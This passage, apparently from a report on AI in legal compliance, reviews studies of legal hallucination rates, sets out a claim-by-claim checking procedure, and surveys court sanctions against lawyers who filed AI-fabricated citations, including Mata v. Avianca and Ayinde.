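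Two translations can also differ because the law is unclear. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models translate ten EU provisions, then used a solver to list the combinations of facts on which any two translations disagreed. Translations with very similar structures still gave different verdicts in many cases. The models split evenly over whether Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree on this point.

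A company can use the same method without knowing which translation is right. A solver given both versions of line 3 would return the case in which nobody has shown the risk to be either likely or unlikely. A lawyer could then decide that case before the program handles real breaches.

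## Checking citations and claims against the source

Someone has to check a verdict's statements about the law against the source, whether the verdict comes from a model or from code that a model wrote. Researchers usually call a false statement of this kind a hallucination. Published hallucination rates for legal questions range from about 1% to almost 90%, partly because researchers tested very different systems and partly because they counted different things.

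### Answers from memory

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested what four models remember of American case law, without giving them any legal text to consult. They asked 14 kinds of question about 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of federal court, more than 800,000 questions in all. The easier questions were about which court had decided a case or who wrote the opinion, while the harder ones required the models to give a quotation or say whether two decisions agreed.

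For nine kinds of question, the researchers could compare the answers with existing records. They counted every mismatch as a hallucination but did not count refusals. GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. No database records the answers to the other five kinds, such as the central holding of a case (the legal point it decided). For these, the researchers asked each question twice and counted the pairs of answers that contradicted each other. This test misses mistakes that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

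The models did best on famous Supreme Court cases and worst on trial court decisions. They also tended to accept false premises. When the researchers asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it never overruled, the models often gave one. Llama 2 rarely did, but it often denied that a real case or judge existed.

All four models are obsolete, and these rates don't show how a current model would perform with the text in its context. But the models tended to answer "yes" whenever the researchers asked whether a case was real, so asking a chatbot to confirm a citation is still a poor substitute for looking it up.

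### Commercial research tools

Legal publishers turned to RAG. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that it cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they could not pick only those the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned recent legal changes or differences between courts, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

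The researchers graded every answer by hand. A fourth grader, working only from the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85%. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source did not support. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, or answered correctly without citing anything.

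| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% | 175 |

GPT-4 without a search step hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review in LLRX, an online journal for legal researchers. RAG therefore seems to have helped, but the rates depend heavily on how often a tool declines to answer. Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's answers were also longer, which left more room for mistakes.

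A quick look at the citation would miss many of the errors. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real decision, but did not mention that the court struck down the law in that decision. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court case, which no state court can do. The grading did not fully account for omissions, because an answer counted as correct if what it said was right. The share of answers that are unsafe for compliance work could therefore be higher than 17 to 33%.

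The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, since Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's practice guides. The company also said its own tests had found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool but had not received it. They then obtained access, ran the questions in late May and found the 33% rate.

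The dispute was partly about definitions. LexisNexis's promise was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues pointed out that a tool could keep such a promise by linking to the same famous case in every answer.

The products have changed since the spring of 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. Afane and colleagues' newer results show that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI still need checking, but not whether they have improved, because the researchers asked a different kind of question.

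### Counting errors claim by claim

A grade for a whole answer doesn't show whether it contains one mistake or ten. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) instead counted individual claims in answers about the GDPR in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. It covered eight systems, each pairing one of four models with either BM25 (a keyword search) or E5 (a semantic search).

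The 317 questions come from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark that Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) describe in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the two laws, and a legal expert reviewed them. Each system answered each question from ten passages it retrieved. Checking software then split the answer into claims and compared each claim with the passages and the reference answer. A claim counted as unsupported if neither backed it.

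The claim-level rate is the share of an answer's claims that are unsupported, averaged over all answers. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim.

| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level rate | GDPR: answer-level rate | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claim-level rate | Civil code: answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
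| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
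| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |

A low claim-level rate can still leave many answers with an error. BM25 with GPT-5 made about 18 claims per GDPR answer, and 1.5% of them were unsupported. If errors occurred independently, the share of answers with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.015)^17.9 ≈ 24%

Unsupported claims appeared in 30 of 149 answers (20.1%), a lower share than the 1.5% rate would predict, because the errors clustered. The 30 answers contained 51 unsupported claims, and half of those answers had more than one. The clustering was stronger than this comparison suggests, because the 1.5% figure gives short and long answers equal weight. Across all of the roughly 2,670 claims, the rate was 1.9%, which would predict an error in about 29% of answers. A reviewer who finds one unsupported claim in an answer has good reason to read the rest of it more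 closely.

The answer-level error rate depends as much on the number of claims in an answer as on the claim-level error rate. On the GDPR, E5 with Mixtral had three times the claim-level error rate of BM25 with GPT-5 but almost the same answer-level rate, because it made a third as many claims. Its shorter answers covered 56% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 78% for GPT-5's. A company that asks for brief answers may get fewer errors to correct but more omissions, which are harder to notice.

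When the search missed something, GPT-5 apparently filled the gap from its training, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. On the GDPR, E5 retrieved text covering about 65% of the points in the reference answers, and BM25 about 86%. With E5, 8.6% of GPT-5's claims were correct but absent from the retrieved passages, compared with 1.6% with BM25.

### Unsupported, contradicted and irrelevant claims

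These rates measure faithfulness more than correctness. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, about half of the claims matched the reference answer. Nearly all the others had support in the retrieved passages but were not part of that answer, and the 1.5% excludes them. Some were probably harmless background, while others may have been real rules that did not apply to the question.

Das and colleagues also reported contradicted claims separately, because a claim that conflicts with the law is worse than one the source doesn't mention. Contradicted claims should be a subset of unsupported ones, but on the civil code, BM25 with GPT-5 had a contradicted rate of 6.1% and an unsupported rate of 1.2%. The two rates therefore cannot come from counting the same claims in the same way.

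The software was also very poor at recognising contradictions. When Das and colleagues compared its labels with the legal expert's, they found that it had caught one of the seven contradicted claims about the GDPR and wrongly flagged about 37 others. On the civil code, it caught 8 of 24 and wrongly flagged about 25. Their conclusion that GPT-5 contradicts the evidence less often than GPT-4 is therefore weakly supported. Even when judging whether the evidence supported a claim, the software made enough mistakes that a difference of one or two points between systems is weak evidence that one is better.

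### Questions with a false premise

One benchmark question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to correct the question first. GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval made no unsupported claims on the benchmark's 13 false-premise questions, but 13 is a very small sample.

A legal expert outside the project then wrote 142 new questions, including 26 with false premises about the GDPR. BM25 with GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in 31% of its answers to those 26, about twice its rate on general GDPR questions, and in 32% of its answers to questions with false premises about the civil code. E5 with GPT-4 had lower rates, 12% for the GDPR and 6.5% for the civil code. The difficulty may depend on the premise, because the commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were more accurate on false-premise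 questions than on any other kind.

The expert's questions also changed which system looked best. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest answer-level rate on the civil code in the benchmark, but its rate rose from 8% to 34% on the new questions. On those questions, E5 with GPT-4 had the lowest rates for both laws, 4% and 8.5%. Das and colleagues conclude that the original pattern held, which is true of Llama's weak results but not of the ranking of the best systems. A company choosing between two good systems should test them on questions its own staff have written.

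### Legal warrant

Even a claim that matches its source word for word can be wrong for the person asking. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that evaluators should check whether the cited authority justifies the claim in the case at hand, a property they call legal warrant. The source must exist, support the claim, apply to the place and procedure in question, be in effect on the relevant date, and have the legal force that the answer gives it. An answer that presents an agency's FAQ as binding law fails the last requirement.

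Their main example is someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers "yes" and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the next subparagraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who read that answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

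Similar errors can occur with Article 33. In the table below, each row is a possible answer for the Lyon travel agency with the source it cites:

| Claim and citation | Source exists | Passage supports it | Claim has warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small businesses have five working days (Article 33(8)) | No | No | No |
| An outside payroll firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours (Article 33(2)) | Yes | No | No |
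| The notice goes to "the Commissioner" (Article 33(1), UK version) | Yes | Yes | No, wrong country |
| The agency has 96 hours (Article 33(1), Commission proposal) | Yes | Yes | No, not in force |
| The limit is 72 hours from becoming aware, where feasible (Article 33(1), current EU text) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on six questions. For each, they wrote a confident answer based on a general rule, a refusal and a qualified answer. All 18 answers passed the existence check because none named an invented source, but five of the six confident answers lacked warrant. They tested no real model and chose questions likely to defeat simple checks, so the pilot does not measure how common such failures are.

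The pilot is also weaker evidence against simpler measures than it first appears. Under Taranukhin and Shwartz's own sentence-level labels, the same five answers had only partial support or none, so a reviewer who rejected anything short of full support would have caught all five without considering warrant. The extra questions about place, date and legal force should matter most when the wording does match, as in the third and fourth rows above, and the pilot hardly tests such cases.

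The six refusals passed because they contained no unwarranted claims, although each withheld help that the law would have supported. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore score separately whether a system should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for a missing fact, issued a warning, corrected the question or declined. They estimate that labelling 250 questions this way would take experts 125 to 250 hours. They accept that their proposal becomes less urgent if the new labels rarely change the ranking or diagnosis of real systems.

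### Right answers with wrong reasons

More companies now use agents, which plan several steps and call tools such as a statute search before answering. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agent setups on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. A language model with a checklist for each task checked the agent's whole record of work for 27 kinds of error. Nineteen concern the law, such as ignoring an exception or citing the wrong paragraph, and eight concern the process, such as misreading a search result.

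The best setup, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, still made at least one error in 89% of its runs. This rate doesn't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept closed questions (those with a fixed answer) only if six other models had failed them on all four attempts. There were also 27 kinds of error, so a run had many ways to include at least one.

When agents answered closed questions correctly, an average of 68% of the runs still contained a legal error along the way, and 37% contained a process error. A reviewer who checks only the final answer would miss these errors. The faulty reasoning could then end up in the compliance file, where a colleague might apply it to the next case.

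Changing an agent's workflow reduced process errors more than legal errors. GPT-5.4 made process errors in 46% of runs under LawThinker, a workflow designed for law, and in 60% under ReAct, a general one. It made legal errors in about 90% of runs under both.

As in the GDPR answers, errors clustered. Mistakes about deadlines and about how to appeal occurred together 2.8 times as often as they would by chance. Someone who finds a wrong deadline in an agent's work should therefore check the appeal route next.

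### A checking procedure

An answer with 18 claims can take a long time to check, so it helps to begin with the claims that matter. Taranukhin and Shwartz call a claim consequential if changing whether it is true could change what the reader does. The 72-hour limit is consequential, while a remark that the GDPR is a well-known law usually isn't. For each consequential claim, a reviewer can work through these steps and reject the claim at the first failure:

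1. Confirm that the source exists, down to the paragraph. Software does this well if its database is complete. Dahl and colleagues used eyecite, an open-source program that extracts American case citations, to match them by volume, series and page. For a regulation, a lookup in the official text is enough. The exact paragraph matters because Westlaw's tool once cited a real bankruptcy rule for a paragraph that the rule doesn't contain. This is the cheapest step, and courts have penalised lawyers who skipped it.

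2. Compare each quotation with the original. Software can do this almost perfectly, but the match must be exact. Dahl and colleagues accepted close matches, which suited a memory test but could let through a missing "not" or a 72 changed to 96. A loose search can find the passage, and an exact comparison can then mark every difference. The reviewer should also check whose words they are. Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising intellectual property rights when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced.

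3. Read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Software can prepare this step but not replace it. In Das and colleagues' test, 98% of the claims that the software extracted were valid, although this doesn't show how many it missed. About 15% of the GDPR claims that it marked as supported were not, and about 11% of those on the civil code. The software relied on a GPT-4 model from 2023, so a current model may do better, but a company should measure that before it lets anyone skip the reading. An answer that lists its claims under each provision, as RefWalk's does, makes the reading faster.

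4. Check that the rule is in force for the date, place and procedure in question. Software can compare dates if each document carries its version and start date, and legal databases flag overruled cases. The flag on the cited document is not enough, however. Lexis+ AI gave an outdated test for abortion restrictions and cited a case that no court had overturned. That case described the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The reviewer has to check the status of the rule as well as that of the document describing it.

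5. Look for anything contrary that the answer left out, including exceptions, later amendments and decisions that went the other way. This is where software is least dependable. It can follow cross-references, but even RefWalk usually missed some of the required provisions on the hardest questions. A second search, worded to support the opposite verdict, may find what the first one missed. The reviewer also has to look for duties that remain when an exception applies, such as the duty in Article 33(5) to document every breach. An answer that leaves out such a duty can still pass the first four steps.

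## Court sanctions over fabricated citations

Courts expect whoever signs a filing to have checked that the legal sources it cites exist and support its arguments. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed fake citations generated by language models, and judges have responded with anything from a warning to dismissal of the case. Their orders often describe how the checking failed in more detail than most companies would publish about their own compliance reviews.

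### The duty to check a source

In US federal civil cases, the duty comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer or self-represented party who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A judge who suspects a breach can order the signer to "show cause", meaning explain why the court should not impose a sanction. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, the signer's law firm is also responsible for a breach.

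Rule 11 doesn't cover most disputes over the exchange of evidence, and a judge acting without a request from the other side can't use it to award legal fees. In those situations judges often rely on the court's inherent powers, which cover misconduct in any part of a case but usually require a finding of bad faith. Lawyers also have duties of competence, supervision and honesty towards the court under professional conduct rules, and can lose their licence to practise if they break them.

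England has no single equivalent of Rule 11. Lawyers' professional codes forbid them to mislead the court, and judges can order lawyers to personally pay costs wasted by their conduct. Judges can also refer lawyers to a regulator or, in serious cases, start proceedings for contempt of court.

Lawyers can't defend themselves by blaming the software, because whoever signs a filing certifies it. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that nobody can delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. Buying a specialist product doesn't change that. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), a California case listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a judge asked lawyers to explain one invented and two misrepresented cases. They replied that LexisNexis had marketed their tool, Lexis+ AI, as providing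 "hallucination-free" citations. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the first prominent case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss, and a colleague signed the reply without reading the cases it cited, six of which did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them, Judge Kevin Castel ordered copies from Mata's lawyers, who filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v.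 China Southern Airlines*, was real, and ChatGPT had said it was.

In June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw nothing improper in using AI to help with research. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" of the truth and misleading statements to the court, because they had kept defending the invented cases after Avianca questioned them.

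Castel attached to his ruling a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion, marked as not for citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis at first included the opinion's full text, including links to other fake cases. Within days, both had replaced the text with an image. They now put a warning on decisions that discuss suspected fabrications, but both have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation. A company that builds a RAG system from court opinions needs a similar safeguard, because a search could return the invented case as if it were an authority.

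### Specialist tools and large firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer prepared an outline for a brief using CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini. Colleagues at the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates put its citations into the brief, and nobody checked them. At least two cases did not exist, and several quotations were false. The special master, a retired judge handling disputes over evidence, questioned two of the citations. The lawyers then filed a revised brief that still had six AI-generated errors, and they did not mention AI until he ordered them to explain.

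The special master struck out every version of the brief, refused the evidence the firms' client wanted, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own fees. He spared the individual lawyers because they had admitted what happened and tried to put it right. The false citations had nearly ended up in one of his orders, a prospect he called "scary". Charlotin's account does not establish which of the three tools invented the cases, so the case is weak evidence against any one of them.

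State Farm was the injured party in that dispute, but in August 2026 its own defence lawyers admitted that AI had generated fake cases in a Los Angeles homeowner's lawsuit (CalMatters, *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, 2026).

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) involved Butler Snow, a large firm defending Alabama's former prison commissioner. A partner used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions that a colleague had drafted. Neither the partner nor the two other lawyers responsible for the motions checked the citations. Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to give her order to their clients, to opposing lawyers and to the judges in their other pending cases. She did not fine them, because the number of earlier cases had convinced her that fines and embarrassment were not working.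 She did not sanction the firm, which had a policy against using such tools without approval.

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for invented citations and other AI errors in a motion. The opposing firm had found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell had rules requiring its lawyers to verify AI output, but it acknowledged in its letter to the judge that they had not followed the rules and that a second review had missed the errors.

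### Real cases with false contents

Some of the most instructive decisions concern real authorities that a lawyer misquoted or misdescribed, or false statements of law that a lawyer left in a brief after removing the fake cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, three of the plaintiff's briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations. Her lawyer deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law they had been cited to support. The court held that this did not correct the briefs and called it a cover-up.

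In December 2025 the court dismissed the plaintiff's claims and fined the lawyer $15,500. The amount matches a scale that the Oregon Court of Appeals had recently set, $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation:

15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

A second order, in March 2026, brought the total to $110,204.38, the largest sum that Vaquill found among US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. Most of the total was for the other side's legal fees.

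*Leiske v. Kidd* began with a similar mistake. In January 2026 the defendants told the Delaware court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, false quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks from the invented sentences but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have financial interests aligned with it. Will read the case and found no support for that idea, because the case concerned the use of company money for personal benefit.

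The lawyer insisted that the authorities were real and complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations. She ordered him to explain every step, including who had entered the prompts and whether he had read the decisions before filing the correction.

Will decided the matter on 13 November 2026. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used a search tool that the firm was only testing. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, but he did not verify them himself. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She did not sanction the firm, because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its training.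 She also didn't order the lawyer to take a course on AI, because he had already taken several and led the firm's own training. His clients had won the underlying dispute in February, but that did not excuse the brief.

Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who submitted a filing with false quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning AI. The US Justice Department office that investigates the department's own lawyers found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour and referred him for possible discipline.

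In *Moales v. Land Rover Cherry Hill* (2025), a man representing himself cited two real, well-known Supreme Court decisions on securities for a federal duty that neither supports. The judge called such misuse "the norm rather than the exception" in the man's filings, but only suspected that he had used AI. The court dismissed the complaint for lack of jurisdiction, allowed him to file a new one and warned him about accuracy.

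### England after Ayinde

In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. The law centre that instructed her had not checked the citations, and when the council's lawyers pointed out the fake cases, the law centre dismissed them as cosmetic errors. The barrister had also written that the council "must" house the man while it reviewed its decision, but section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 says "may". To catch that mistake, someone would have had to read the section, not just check that it exists.

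An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The High Court did not accept the barrister's explanation of where the cases came from and found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings. It chose not to start them, partly because she was very junior, but it referred her and the solicitor to their regulators.

In the other case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to the regulator too, because a lawyer can't pass the duty to check citations to a client or an AI tool.

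Lawyers continued to cite fabricated authorities after the ruling. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge. That case is one of at least 25 from 2026 that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in published judgments, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The fabrications include statutes as well as cases.

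### From small fines to lost cases

In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual sanction at $1,500 to $5,000. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that by that December an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations. The largest sums come from fee awards, because opposing lawyers have learned to ask for the cost of exposing the errors. In March 2026, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each as well as their opponents' legal fees. The lawyers had filed more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements, and then challenged the court's right to ask how they had prepared their briefs.

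These amounts are still unusual. Vaquill found a dollar figure for only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, and the median of those was $3,000. Severe professional penalties aren't entirely new. In November 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days, after he hid fabricated citations and blamed an intern for them.

Courts now impose nonmonetary penalties more often, and some of these fall on clients. In September 2026, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A New York federal judge went further and ended a case by ruling against the offending lawyer's side. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To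 Pay $39K* reports that in October the judge also ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. In Ohio, a judge held two lawyers in contempt, fined them and referred them for discipline, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026).

Lawyers who only sign a filing can also be found at fault. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed the filings had violated Rule 11, then set penalties according to each one's role. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed a $3,000 sanction on only two of them. The third, local counsel, had received the brief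 at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

A lawyer's response to the discovery of an error can matter as much as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming answer would probably have earned a lesser sanction. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It told lawyers who learn of such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose the source of the error.

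### Certification rules

Some courts now require a separate statement that someone has checked the sources, a practice individual judges began in 2023. In May of that year, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers appearing before him to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check what it wrote. Several other judges issued similar standing orders. Courts have also required certification from people who had already made mistakes. In *An v. Archblock* (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery required the offending party to identify the parts of any filing created with generative AI and, according to Ropes & Gray, to confirm that a human had reviewed the filing for accuracy. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*.

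In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library reports. That wording covers an invented case whether it came from a chatbot, a legal research product or a careless colleague. But a lawyer who reads it narrowly could check only the names and page numbers and miss a misstated holding.

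The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule of its own and decided against it. The duty to check already exists, so a certificate mainly makes it harder to claim ignorance, and it can't show that anyone did the reading. On 16 November 2026, a New York state senator introduced a bill that would cover judges' writing instead. It would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority in a ruling, and it is broader in that fabricated authority would include a materially false description of a real decision.

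### Counting the cases

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started the main database of court decisions involving AI-invented material because he wanted to know whether invented citations were a problem. He finds decisions through referrals and targeted searches, and software extracts and labels some of the information. To qualify, a decision must discuss AI use more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was unconfirmed.

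On 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 cases. Vaquill downloaded it two days later and counted the US entries:

| Group | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,492 | 68% of all cases |
| All other countries | 692 | 32% of all cases |
| US, self-represented parties | 885 | 59% of US cases |
| US, lawyers | 587 | 39% of US cases |

The remaining US entries concern experts, judges and others. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download date. Most of these entries don't name the tool the lawyer used. Of the 117 that do, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

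The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth quarter had 117 by that date. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. If those figures go by the date of the decision, 1,390 of the 2,334 cases are from 2026 and 944 are older. But the database held only 712 cases in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have found about 230 older decisions since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. The fourth-quarter count also covers little more than half the quarter. At the same pace, the quarter would end with about 200 cases, which would still be a clear fall unless he finds many more.

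The total also varies by tracker. In early June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Most of the difference was in state courts. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 entries by late October, with 64% involving people without a lawyer and 18% involving lawyers. Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents, and warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly.

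Most of the US cases among the 2,184 concern people representing themselves, and many ended with a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions against lawyers. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction. These counts can't show whether self-represented people make mistakes more often than lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

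### Detected errors and undetected ones

Calculating an error rate from the count requires the number of AI-assisted filings, which is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. But a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers adjusted for this by comparing filings with known hallucination cases and with filings from before ChatGPT. This makes their estimate more credible, but it covers only one county and one type of document.

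Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. He may be right about invented authorities, but misgrounding is harder to catch, so court records probably understate it more. Even as fabrications become rarer, the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that a higher court has set aside, according to research described by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

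The court record also provides little evidence of how well models read text supplied to them. Invented citations are the most common type of error in Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), and the text of a nonexistent case can't have been supplied. Misrepresented precedents are also frequent, but in cases such as *Leiske* the lawyer who signed the filing had not checked the contents of the decisions. Misreadings of supplied text, which matter more in compliance work, seldom appear in these orders.

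*Lozano González v. Roberge* (2025), from a housing tribunal in Quebec, is one of the few exceptions. A landlord living in Mexico used ChatGPT to translate articles on lease renewal from the province's civil code. The translation gave the articles a completely different meaning, and he tried to take back the property before the lease ended. The tribunal rejected his request but accepted that he had sincerely believed the translation. Only comparing the translation with the original would have revealed the error.

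## Measuring reliability where one error spoils the work

Court records can't show how often a system makes mistakes, because nobody counts the filings without errors. A company can measure this for its own work by running the system on cases with known answers. This becomes an acceptance test if the company decides beforehand what result would justify using the system.

### Building an acceptance test

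Test cases should resemble the work the system will do, so a company's past files are better than exam questions. Each case should include everything an employee would have had, even irrelevant attachments. It should also include the complete legal text, unless finding that text is part of the system's job.

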